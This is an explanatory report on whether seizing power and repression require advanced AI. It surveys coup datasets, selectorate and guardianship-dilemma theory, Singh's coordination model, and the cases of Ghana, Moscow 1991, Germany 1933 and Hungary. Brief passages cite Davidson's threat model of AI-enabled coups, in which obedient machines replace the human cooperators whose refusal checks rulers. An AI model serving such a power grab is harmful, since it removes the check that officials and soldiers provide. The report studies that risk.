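# Whether seizing power and repressing a population require advanced AI, and which institutional checks prevent them

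## What is a seizure of power, and why does a ruler need other people?

A seizure of power happens when people take control of a state without a lawful claim to it, or when people who already hold office break free of the legal limits on that office. It can happen overnight or over a decade. Those who seize power commonly keep it through repression, which is the use or threat of state coercion, such as surveillance, censorship, arrest or violence, to deter or punish opposition. Both practices are far older than computers. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) became interested in them out of a newer worry that machines able to do the work of soldiers, police and officials might free a ruler from needing those people's consent.

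### Coups, self-coups and executive aggrandizement

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting head of government. The attempt has to be overt, so plots and rumours do not count; governments sometimes invent those to justify a crackdown. The perpetrators have to come from inside the state, so the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 was an invasion rather than a coup. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. A coup also depends heavily on getting armed people to act together, and Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in 1962 because he could not win over the army. Powell and Thyne's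 running list of coups now extends to an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

In a self-coup, a leader already in office takes unlawful powers, usually by closing or bypassing the legislature or the courts. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in 1992. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counted 147 self-coups worldwide between 1950 and 2022. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their data because nobody in them is trying to unseat the executive.

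Executive aggrandizement is slower. An elected leader removes limits on their own power step by step, mostly by legal means. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) gives the example of Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a 2010 referendum on some two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A vote or a lawful decree authorizes each step, so opponents have no single illegal act to resist.

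Syria in 2011 is a clear example of repression. Within weeks of the first mass protests, Bashar al-Asad's government was imprisoning activists and firing live rounds at demonstrators (Svolik, 2012, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*).

An institutional check is a body or group that can block, reverse or punish a leader's act, such as a legislature, a court, an army command, an electorate or a civil service. Romania's army acted as one in December 1989. After Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered the security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest, protests spread across the country and the army refused to keep using force. Ceauşescu was arrested within three days, and he was executed after a summary military trial.

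### Four meanings of "needed"

In this report, "today's AI" means the systems in use by late 2026: face recognition, software that scores people for risk, automated censorship, language models, and software agents that carry out multi-step tasks. "Advanced AI" means AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter for taking and holding power, and that can replace human staff. Researchers can study today's AI by looking at governments that use it, but claims about advanced AI are forecasts based on argument and the direction of technical progress.

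Someone who asserts that AI is "needed" for a takeover may mean any of four things:

- **Takeover is impossible without AI.** A single counterexample refutes this. The officers who ousted Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966 had no AI.
- **AI makes takeover likelier.** Takeovers happen anyway, but more often.
- **AI makes takeover cheaper, or opens it to fewer people.** If a plot that once took 500 accomplices takes 20, groups that could never have recruited 500 can try, and there are fewer recruits to refuse or inform.
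- **AI makes takeover harder to reverse.** The same number of rulers seize power, but they stay longer.

AI can make takeovers more likely without being necessary for them. To use invented numbers, suppose a country has a 1% risk of a takeover each year without AI and a 2% risk with it. Doubling the yearly risk raises the chance of at least one takeover over fifty years from about 39% to about 64%.

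Whether a takeover can be reversed can matter even more. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a free country falls to a takeover, and *q* the yearly chance that a country under a usurper recovers. If both stay constant, the country spends a share *p* / (*p* + *q*) of its years under usurpers in the long run.

| Invented case | Yearly risk of takeover | Yearly chance of recovery | Share of years under usurpers |
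|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Takeover likelier | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Takeover harder to reverse | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| Both | 2% | 2% | 50% |

In the third row, AI causes no extra takeovers per century of freedom, yet the country spends more than three times as many years under usurpers. Past takeovers without AI disprove the claim that takeover is impossible without it, but they don't settle the other three claims.

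### Why no ruler governs alone

A ruler's orders have no effect until other people carry them out. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) lists the staff that dictators have always needed: censors, propagandists, police officers, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats. A ruler also needs soldiers, engineers and ordinary workers to obey him. All these people are his cooperators, and any of them may shirk, steal, leak or conspire.

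Selectorate theory builds a general account of politics on this dependence. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the selectorate from the winning coalition. The selectorate, *S*, is the people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, *S* is roughly the electorate and *W* is a large fraction of it, while in a military junta *W* may be a dozen generals.

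The size of *W* shapes how a leader spends. A leader with $100 million to hand out (another invented figure) could give $1 million to each member of a coalition of 100. In a coalition of a million, each member would get only $100, so the leader does better to build roads and clinics that all of them use. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the larger the winning coalition, the more emphasis leaders place on effective public policy.

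Supporters are more loyal when *W* is small relative to *S*, because a supporter who deserts to a challenger may not get a place in the challenger's coalition. If there are a million candidates for a hundred places, deserting is very risky. The LessWrong page *selectorate theory* lists rules for rulers from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular version of the theory, and one of them is to keep a large pool of people who could replace dissenters. Democratic leaders lack this protection. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write that leaders find it harder to hold on to office in systems where good policy is also good politics.

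In selectorate theory, supporters matter mainly for how many there are and how much the ruler must give them to keep their loyalty. Svolik starts from the threat they pose to the ruler. He distinguishes two problems that every dictator faces. The problem of authoritarian control is the threat from the masses excluded from power. The problem of authoritarian power-sharing is the threat from the dictator's allies, whom he needs because almost no dictator has enough resources to rule alone. Power-sharing is hard because no independent authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and because either side may resort to violence.

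Allies have overthrown more dictators than the public has. Svolik collected every authoritarian leader who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20 and foreign powers removed 16. Svolik calls any forced removal by an insider a coup, which is broader than Powell and Thyne's usage, and he leaves out dictators who died of natural causes or left by an established procedure. His counts also understate the public's role, since insiders sometimes remove a ruler because the public has already turned against him.

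Svolik also describes how a ruler can escape his allies' control. When a dictator grabs a little more power, the allies may let it pass because they are unsure that a rebellion would succeed. He can then grab more, and after enough successful grabs they can no longer credibly threaten him. Stalin reached that point and ruled until his fatal stroke. Svolik expects such careers to be rare, because the allies can still rebel at any step before the last.

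### Guards who can depose the ruler

A ruler who relies on soldiers to repress the opposition risks being overthrown by them, because the weapons and organisation they need for repression also let them turn on him. Soldiers who know that he cannot survive without them can also make large demands. According to Svolik, Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and underequipped to limit these risks. But an army too weak to depose a ruler may also be too weak to protect him. Political scientists call this trade-off the guardianship dilemma.

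McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think the usual version of the argument leaves something out. In their model a general decides whether to attempt a coup while another enemy, foreign or domestic, threatens the government. A general who overthrows the ruler inherits that enemy. Let *p* now stand for the general's chance of beating the ruler, *e* for his chance of beating the enemy, *c* for the cost of attempting a coup, and *b* for the value of his present position on a scale where ruling the country himself is worth 1. Staying loyal is worth *e* × *b* to him. A coup is worth *e* × *p* − *c*. He rebels only if

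*e* × (*p* − *b*) > *c*.

A stronger enemy lowers *e*, which lowers the left-hand side. With invented values of *p* = 0.75, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, a general who would beat the enemy three times in four rebels, because the left-hand side is 0.34, which is more than 0.2. The same general with the same army stays loyal if he would beat the enemy only one time in three, because the left-hand side is then 0.15, which is less than 0.2.

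Serious threats can thus keep an army loyal, provided the ruler knows how serious they are. If the general knows more than the ruler does, the ruler may arm him against a strong enemy that turns out to be weak, which gives the general the means to stage a coup.

*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) describes a second form of disloyalty, in which the army stands aside while an uprising or rebellion removes the ruler, as Romania's army did. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to fight for the old one. Paine argues that a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement endangers the entire elite, including the officers. This considerably narrows McMahon and Slantchev's result, because generals can tolerate some threats that would be deadly to the ruler.

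Many rulers have protected themselves by promoting people who are no danger to them. The loyalty-competence trade-off is a ruler's choice between able subordinates, who could overthrow him, and loyal ones, who govern badly. Gunitsky's example is the beloved general who is best placed to start a coup because he wins wars. In Egorov and Sonin's model, this trade-off can get worse over time. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises what he stands to lose if he falls, so he puts more weight on loyalty. Better-informed subordinates then have no chance of stopping a catastrophic decision, and Egorov and Sonin give Mao's Great Leap Forward as an example.

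McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers gain by choosing incompetent officers. They argue that a ruler has to pay for weapons and salaries but not for competence, so he does better with able officers on a tight budget than with loyal incompetents who squander a large one. They cite the fate of Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the Iran-Iraq War as evidence. Even if they are right, the ruler ends up with a weaker army, since one short of resources also fights less well. The disagreement is over whether he should limit the army's resources or the competence of its officers.

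Some researchers expect AI to replace the people a ruler has to bargain with, but Gunitsky expects it to make rulers newly dependent on the engineers who run it.

### How widespread autocratization is

Autocratization is any substantial movement of a country away from democracy, sudden or gradual, so the term covers both coups against elected governments and executive aggrandizement. The V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) Institute at the University of Gothenburg counts autocratizing countries each year. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Only 18 were democratizing in 2025. The report classed 92 countries as autocracies and 87 as democracies. About 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies, up from 50% twenty years earlier.

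V-Dem's main measure is the Liberal Democracy Index, a score from 0 to 1 based largely on expert ratings. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts contribute to V-Dem's data. The first of the index's two components, electoral democracy, covers the quality of elections, individual rights, and freedom of expression, of the media and of association. The second, liberal limits on power, covers whether courts and parliament are independent enough to restrain the executive, whether the law binds those who govern, and whether the state respects citizens' basic freedoms. If a president wins fair elections and then packs the courts, the country's score falls first on the second component. Denmark, Sweden and Norway had the highest scores in 2025.

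The headline counts come from related measures. Nord and colleagues use only the electoral component to decide whether a country is autocratizing, and count it once yearly falls of more than 0.01 add up to more than 0.1 within several years. They use a separate classification, built on the same data, to divide countries into democracies and autocracies. Given the uncertainty they report, there could be anywhere from 74 to 95 democracies and from 84 to 105 autocracies, so the narrow lead of autocracies may not be real. The share of people living in autocracies depends heavily on India, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy and which holds more than a sixth of the world's population. Reclassifying India would lower that share from 74% to below 60%. The margins of error also don't account for mistakes that most of the experts share.

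The figure of 44 is slightly below the record of 50, set in 2021, partly because V-Dem stops counting a country once its slide ends, regardless of the outcome. Russia and Türkiye have left the list because they are now stable autocracies.

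## How do military coups succeed without advanced technology?

Soldiers have tried to overthrow governments hundreds of times since 1950, and about half the attempts worked. Most plotters had little more than rifles, some vehicles and access to a radio or television studio. Some successful groups had fewer than a hundred men, which raises the question of why the rest of the army didn't stop them.

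### The record since 1950

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They checked 1,259 alleged coups from fourteen earlier lists and rejected about 800 that they could not confirm or that did not fit their definition. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have become less frequent since.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
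|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

Outside Europe, which has twelve cases, regions differ far more in how often officers attempt coups than in how often those attempts succeed. By 2024 the running list had grown to 491 attempts, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* puts the number of successes at 245, still about half.

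The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists more than twice as many events as Powell and Thyne do. Its 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026 are 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The project includes a wider range of perpetrators, and in 2025 it added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Its coup success rate is 54% excluding conspiracies and 41% including them.

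The gap between those two percentages is a reason for caution about the familiar claim that about half of coup attempts succeed. Most plotters who expect to fail never try, and the police catch others before they can, so a disaffected colonel picked at random would have much worse odds than the officers who attempted coups.

### The coups of 2020 to 2026

Coups became rarer after the Cold War, partly because the superpowers lost interest in backing them, according to GZERO Media's *Coups ain't what they used to be* (2022). Africa has since had a new wave. In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, the political scientists Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell list eleven successful military takeovers there between 2020 and December 2025: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Soldiers also took power in Myanmar in 2021.

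Failed coups are harder to count than successful ones. Ben Hammou and Powell call the December 2025 attempt in Benin the fifth African failure since 2020, but Powell had already named five for Index on Censorship, all between 2021 and 2023. If Benin was the sixth failure and Niger in August 2026 the seventh, African plotters have succeeded in 11 of 18 attempts since 2020.

The most recent cases vary a good deal. In Madagascar, an elite army unit turned against President Andry Rajoelina during mass protests by young people. The military took over on 14 October 2025, and the African Union suspended the country (UNDP, 2026). The next month, senior officers in Guinea-Bissau deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and in effect annulled an election that both he and his main opponent claimed to have won. In Benin, armed men in uniform announced on state television that they had suspended the constitution,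 but the government regained full control a day later.

The failed 2026 coup in Niger targeted a junta. Its leader, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, had overthrown an elected president in 2023, blaming him for failing to contain jihadist insurgents, but the violence then got worse. AP (2026) reported that on 29 August 2026 young soldiers, some from the south-west, where the violence was severe, took officers hostage at an air base in the capital and opened fire on several sites. The presidential guard held the palace and retook the base with help from Russian forces. In *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), Ben Hammou describes a feedback loop in which juntas promise security, fail to provide it, and lose the support of the junior officers who do the fighting.

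Researchers disagree about whether one coup encourages the next. The political scientist Naunihal Singh thinks recent plotters have learned more from their own countries' long histories of military intervention than from their neighbours. He thinks coups cluster because neighbouring states face the same insurgencies and also have weak governments. Ben Hammou and Powell think plotters do watch foreign coups but wait until the rewards look worth the risk. For example, Egypt's Free Officers took power in 1952, but their imitators in Iraq succeeded only in 1958, after Gamal Abdel Nasser had become a hero across the region. Most statistical tests cover only the one to three years after a coup, so they would miss a delay that long. But if the delay can be any length, almost any two coups can be linked, which makes this explanation hard to test.

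### Why officers join the side they expect to win

Singh's theory concerns what happens once a coup attempt is under way. For *Seizing Power* (2014), he catalogued 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He compares three ways of thinking about a coup, which Lawfare's review lists as battles, elections and coordination games. If coups are battles, the stronger force wins. If they are elections, officers back the side they prefer, and the more popular side wins. If they are coordination games, each officer does best by doing what the others do, whichever side he prefers.

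Singh argues for the third. Few officers want to shoot at their colleagues, and all want to avoid ending up on the losing side. They also have to choose sides with very little information. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how hard it is for soldiers on the spot to judge whether a coup is succeeding, and how dangerous a wrong guess can be.

A small model makes the logic clearer. Suppose an officer gains *a* if he joins a coup that succeeds and loses *b* if he joins one that fails, while staying in barracks is worth 0 to him either way. Let *p* now stand for the probability he gives to the coup succeeding. Joining is then worth *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b* to him on average, which is positive only if

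*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Failed plotters often go to prison or die, so *b* is usually larger than *a*. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the officer joins only if he thinks the coup has a more than 75% chance of succeeding.

Suppose every officer will join a coup only if he thinks it has at least a 75% chance of success, and each initially puts the chance at 40%. They all stay in barracks and the coup fails, even if they all dislike the government. Now suppose the plotters announce on national radio that they have taken control. Officers know that plotters who are about to win usually get on the air and that those about to lose usually don't. If 90% of likely winners and 15% of likely losers manage to broadcast, hearing the announcement should multiply the odds of success by 90/15, or six. Odds of 40 to 60 become 240 to 60, a probability of 80%. That is above every officer's threshold,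 so they all join, and the coup succeeds because they do, even though none of them has changed his opinion of the government.

The announcement's being public matters because each officer's safety depends on what his colleagues do. If he read the same claim in a private letter, he would not know whether they had read it too. When he hears it on the radio, he knows that the rest of the army has heard it. Officers differ in how much they have to lose. One with *b* = 9 needs 90% confidence and would ignore the broadcast, but he may change his mind once he sees others acting on it.

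In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-assisted coups, discusses Singh's book and imagines plotters who control a tenth of an army. They would lose an open fight against the other nine-tenths. But those soldiers may not know that most of their colleagues also oppose the coup, and asking around is dangerous when the plotters may already be in charge. A minority can therefore win with few active supporters, provided that many others do nothing.

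A broadcast helps coup plotters only if people believe it. In Benin, the plotters appeared on television and still lost within a day. In Niger, state television went off the air for just over an hour (Ehigiator, 2026, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*). The defence minister then used it to announce that his forces had responded. During the fighting, an analyst told AP that more troops were heading for the capital, but it was unclear which side they would support.

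Singh finds a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to project control. The correlation alone does not prove his theory, because a force strong enough to win a battle is also better able to capture a television station. Cases where the weaker side won are more informative.

### Generals, colonels and sergeants

Singh sorts coups by whether they begin at the top, middle or bottom of the military hierarchy, and finds that generals are the most likely to succeed and enlisted men the least. He theorizes that the difference comes from each group's means of shaping expectations as well as the weapons it commands.

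Generals can carry out a coup in a meeting. Davidson describes a common tactic from the book, in which the leaders assemble the senior commanders, announce that the army is taking power and that everyone present has agreed, and wait. Some commanders may have agreed and others may have been vague, but when nobody objects, each concludes that the rest support the coup. Colonels and majors command troops but cannot summon their superiors, so they have to persuade the rest of the army through visible actions and public claims. Sergeants and private soldiers have no authority over other units, and their coups begin as mutinies.

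Junior as well as senior soldiers have attempted coups. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, identified who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of them and civilians only a few. Senior officers were the largest group, but middle-ranking and junior soldiers led a substantial share.

### Accra in 1981 and Moscow in 1991

On 31 December 1981 Jerry Rawlings, a former air force flight lieutenant, overthrew Ghana's elected president, Hilla Limann. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports that only ten soldiers carried out the coup, a figure it takes from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. Singh classes it as a coup from the bottom, the kind least likely to succeed. Rawlings went on national radio and called for a revolution, and the government fell. He ruled until 2001, the last eight years as elected president.

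Ten men could not have defeated the army in battle, but Rawlings had unusual advantages. He had led a successful revolt of junior ranks in June 1979 and handed power to Limann a few months later, so soldiers across the country knew his name and had seen him win. Ghana's officers had also watched several governments fall since 1966. In the model's terms, they started with a high *p*, so a modest signal was enough to carry them over the threshold. Many in the lower ranks also admired Rawlings, which helped him, and it is hard to separate the effect of their admiration from that of their belief that he would win.

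The Soviet plotters of August 1991 had almost everything that Rawlings lacked. Their committee included the defence minister, the head of the KGB (the security and intelligence service) and the interior minister, who commanded the police. On 18 August they confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. The next day they sent tanks into Moscow and announced on state television that he was too ill to govern, but by 21 August the coup had failed.

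The coup's leaders had left Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, free. He climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced the coup, and that evening's state television news showed him doing it. At a press conference, the hands of the coup committee's nominal leader, Gennady Yanayev, visibly trembled. Crowds gathered to protect the parliament, some tank crews sided with them, and commanders of the KGB's own assault unit refused to storm the building.

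The earlier arithmetic can also lower officers' confidence in a coup. Suppose officers gave the committee an 80% chance that morning, and plotters in real control would be only a fifth as likely as failing ones to let such pictures go out. Seeing the pictures cuts the odds from 4 to 1 to 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%, so an officer who needs a 75% chance to join now stays out. An order to fire on civilians makes officers even less likely to join, because they would face worse consequences if the coup failed.

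The failed coup in Moscow is strong evidence against the view that the bigger force wins. It is weaker evidence against the view that popularity decides, since the coup was unpopular in Moscow and some officers surely refused because they thought the order was wrong. Commanders would keep their men in barracks whether they feared being blamed for a massacre or were horrified by the idea, so their refusal alone does not show which motive they had.

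Foreign troops can be an exception to this logic. Davidson and colleagues also cite Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba. French paratroopers restored him within two days, in February 1964, so the coup failed under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. The paratroopers took their orders from Paris, so they did not need to guess which side Gabonese officers would take. The Russians who helped Niger's junta in 2026 were in a similar position, and armed machines that obeyed a single commander would be too.

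### Public support before and after a coup

Public opinion seems to matter less on the day of a coup than in the years around it. Ben Hammou and Powell report that support for army rule in Benin rose from less than 11% of those surveyed in 2013 to about a third, but the coup there failed. Popularity may still help a coup, partly because cheering crowds can make officers expect it to succeed.

In *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, Yekple and Mitkov (2026) find that Africans mostly want a short intervention. In surveys by the research network Afrobarometer, 66% reject military rule, but 54% would accept a takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Between 2002 and 2020 the median coup leader handed over power after 22 days, but since 2020 the leaders in Chad and Gabon have held elections that confirmed them in office, and none of the other takeovers up to 2025 has led back to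 civilian rule.

Keeping power takes more cooperation than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it gave way to a more democratic one.

### Do rich, stable democracies escape coups?

There is a good deal of evidence for the common belief that military coups do not happen in rich, long-established democracies. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that poverty made a successful coup significantly more likely. The Globalist cites an estimate that each doubling of income per head cuts the probability of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region. If that held at every level of income, a country eight times richer than another would have about 3% to 22% of its risk.

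The link between income and coups may reflect some other factor. In *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000) found that the level of income had only a weak effect, while a recession in the previous year raised the probability of a coup attempt by 47%. Their model covers autocracies, so it doesn't show whether wealth protects democracies from coups.

A sudden change in a country's politics or economy may be a better warning of a coup than its long-term condition alone, according to LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a project by master's students that covered 150 countries over four decades. The type of government matters too. Davidson told AXRP that coups are very rare in robust democracies.

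Singh's theory offers an explanation for the lack of coups in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues write that soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If officers give a coup a 1% chance of success, they will hardly react to the broadcast that persuaded everyone in the earlier example. The broadcast multiplies their odds of 1 to 99 by six, which raises the probability to just under 6%, far below any sensible threshold for joining. Plotters can foresee that officers won't join, so they don't attempt a coup.

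France comes closest to an example of a successful coup in a rich democracy. In May 1958 army officers and settlers seized control in Algiers, paratroopers took Corsica, and parliament voted Charles de Gaulle into power under the threat of a landing near Paris. In April 1961 four generals seized Algiers again, this time against de Gaulle. He went on television and radio to order soldiers not to obey them, conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, and the revolt collapsed within days. French officers did try to use force against their government, but neither case is a clear success, because a legal vote completed the change of 1958 and the 1961 revolt failed.

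The definitions also exclude other possible counterexamples. Chile is excluded because it was not rich, although it had elected civilian governments for about forty years before its 1973 coup. Argentina was one of the world's richest countries before its first modern coup, in 1930, but its democracy was young. Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they shrink the sample and bias it toward the conclusion. The word "stable" is a particular problem because a democracy that has a coup no longer counts as stable.

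Even a long record without a successful coup would not rule out a meaningful risk of one. If 25 rich, stable democracies each went 75 years without a successful coup, the record would cover 1,875 country-years. Assuming each year is an independent trial, a true risk above 0.16% a year would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one coup in that time, so higher risks look implausible. But at 0.16% a year, a country would still have about an 8% chance of a coup over fifty years.

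The years were not independent trials, however, because most of these countries grew rich together, belonged to the same alliances and absorbed the same ideas about what armies are for. If the 1,875 country-years carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the upper limit on the risk of a coup rises to about 3% a year, or 78% over fifty years, though the true risk is probably far lower. The record is good evidence that coups are rare in such countries under conditions like those since 1945, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if officers stopped expecting one another to stay loyal.

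It also covers only attempts to remove a leader from office. Davidson considers mature democracies fairly safe from military coups but much less safe from power grabs by their own presidents and prime ministers.

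## How do elected leaders remove the limits on their own power?

An elected leader who wants to escape legal limits already controls a budget and a police force, and often has a majority in parliament. With that majority, he can change the law before giving orders, so officials can follow them legally, whereas a general plotting a coup has to persuade other officers to break the law with him.

### Why gradual takeovers meet less resistance

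Executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders remove the limits on their own power, has largely replaced the open coup as the way democracies fall. Bermeo argues that open-ended coups and crude election-day fraud have become rarer since the Cold War, partly because foreign governments began to punish them, while leaders have turned to slower methods that keep elections going. In a January 2025 policy brief, the V-Dem Institute counted 99 episodes of autocratization that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Of these, 64 began after 1993, and elected leaders have mainly driven the recent ones. Coups still happen, as they have in Africa since 2020, but mostly where democracy was already weak.

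*Keeping the Democratic Façade* (Lührmann and Lindberg, 2018) describes the modern process as a game of deception. The leader keeps the parliament, courts and elections but changes who controls them.

Gradual steps can work because the opposition doesn't know whether more will follow. Suppose a leader plans ten measures, each of which would make the opposition lose 1 unit of influence, and a general strike that would stop him would use up 3 units. A strike isn't worthwhile to stop a single measure, but stopping all ten at the start would preserve 10 units. If the opposition puts the probability that the other nine measures will follow at *p*, striking against the first one preserves 10*p* + (1 − *p*) units on average. That exceeds 3 only if *p* is above 2/9, or about 22%. Tanks outside parliament would push everyone's estimate close to 100%. A bill to lower the retirement age of judges might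 leave it at 10%, because ordinary governments pass such bills too.

Opponents who wait for clearer evidence can lose the strength to act on it. Suppose that after five measures the opposition is certain of the leader's plan, but he has by now replaced the judges and police chiefs who might have sided with the strikers. A strike would now hurt the opposition as much as six measures would, and it could stop only the five that remain, so it still isn't worthwhile. The opposition was too unsure to strike earlier and is too weak now, so resistance never made sense at any point. An open self-coup reveals the leader's plan while opponents can still resist. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers voted it down within hours.

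### Germany from January to July 1933

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, although the Nazi party had never won a majority in a free election. It held 196 of the 584 seats in the Reichstag, the German parliament, and had lost two million votes between the elections of July and November 1932. Hindenburg could have refused, as he had the previous August. He agreed this time because the conservatives around him, led by the former chancellor Franz von Papen, wanted a government with mass support and thought they could control Hitler in a cabinet with only two other Nazis.

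A general strike had defeated a military coup in 1920, and the Social Democrats and the trade unions could have called another. But about six million Germans were out of work, which made a strike look hopeless, and Hitler's appointment was lawful, so they decided to wait until he broke the constitution. The Communists did call for a strike, but they and the Social Democrats would not work together.

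On the night of 27 February, six days before a new election, fire gutted the Reichstag building. The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, let the police hold people without charge, and allowed the national government to take over the German states. He could have refused to sign, but he accepted Hitler's claim that a Communist uprising had begun. The constitution let the Reichstag revoke such a decree, but Hindenburg had dissolved parliament on 1 February at Hitler's request. Judges treated the decree as valid. Bavaria's government held out until 9 March and gave way when the army would not protect it.

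The police then arrested thousands of Communists. In Prussia, which covered more than half the country, they answered to Hermann Göring, one of two Nazis in the cabinet besides Hitler. Papen had removed Prussia's Social Democratic government by emergency decree in July 1932, so the ministers most likely to use Germany's largest police force against the Nazis were already gone. Göring also swore in some 50,000 Nazi and nationalist paramilitaries as auxiliary police. Officers could have refused to make the arrests, but a lawful minister had ordered them under a lawful decree.

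Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9% of the vote on 5 March, and they needed their nationalist allies for a bare majority. On 23 March Hitler asked the Reichstag for the Enabling Act, which would let his cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that contradicted the constitution. All 81 Communist deputies were in custody, in hiding or abroad, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were also missing. Stormtroopers lined the hall. Because the act amended the constitution, it needed the support of two-thirds of the deputies present. It passed by 444 to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it.

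The act would have reached the required two-thirds even if every missing deputy, including those under arrest, had attended and voted no. The 444 votes in favour were 68.6% of the full house of 647. But the act needed the Catholic Centre Party and its Bavarian sister party, which cast 91 of those votes. Had they voted no, it would have had 353 of 538 votes, or 65.6%, and failed by six. The Centre's leader, Ludwig Kaas, feared violence against his members and the dismissal of Catholic civil servants, and Hitler had promised to respect the courts and the churches. Kaas asked for the promise in writing but never received it. If the Centre had refused, Hitler could have arrested more deputies, but he would have lost much of the appearance of legality that kept judges, officials and army officers obedient.

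The government banned the Social Democrats on 22 June 1933. The remaining parties dissolved themselves under pressure by 5 July, and a law of 14 July made the Nazi party the only legal one. Hindenburg could still have dismissed Hitler, and the army could have enforced the dismissal. Neither wanted to. Hindenburg trusted Hitler by then, and the generals welcomed rearmament and the destruction of the left. When Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler took over the president's powers as well.

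### Hungary from 2010 to 2022

Viktor Orbán's takeover in Hungary involved very little violence and took far longer than the German one, which was very violent and lasted less than six months. In 2010 his party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, according to *Hungary's new opportunity for democracy*, a commentary in CIVICUS Lens, which is published by an international alliance of civil society groups. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members could amend or replace the constitution without a referendum. Fidesz passed a new constitution in April 2011 with only its coalition's votes.

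Hungary's Constitutional Court was the body best placed to resist, and at first it did. In October 2010 it struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay. Parliament passed the tax again and took away the court's power to review most budget laws. Fidesz also changed the nomination rules so that it could choose judges without the opposition's agreement, and enlarged the court from eleven members to fifteen. By 2013 Fidesz appointees held a majority. That year the party amended the constitution to include several provisions that the court had rejected.

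In Hungary, a new law lowered the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of the country's judges, many of them senior. The European Court of Justice ruled against the law in November 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the vacancies.

Fidesz also rewrote the election rules. It cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, redrew the districts, and abolished the second-round run-offs that had let opposition parties unite behind one candidate. A new rule called winner compensation added a winning candidate's surplus votes to the party's national total, so a large district victory counted twice. CIVICUS Lens notes that Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in both 2014 and 2018 with less than half the vote.

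Hungary's public broadcaster became a mouthpiece for the ruling party, and businessmen close to Orbán bought up private media. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 outlets gave them to a single pro-government foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review. Companies outside Orbán's circle lost access to state contracts. The government used Pegasus, commercial spyware, to hack opponents' phones, and in 2023 it created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate civil society groups and journalists.

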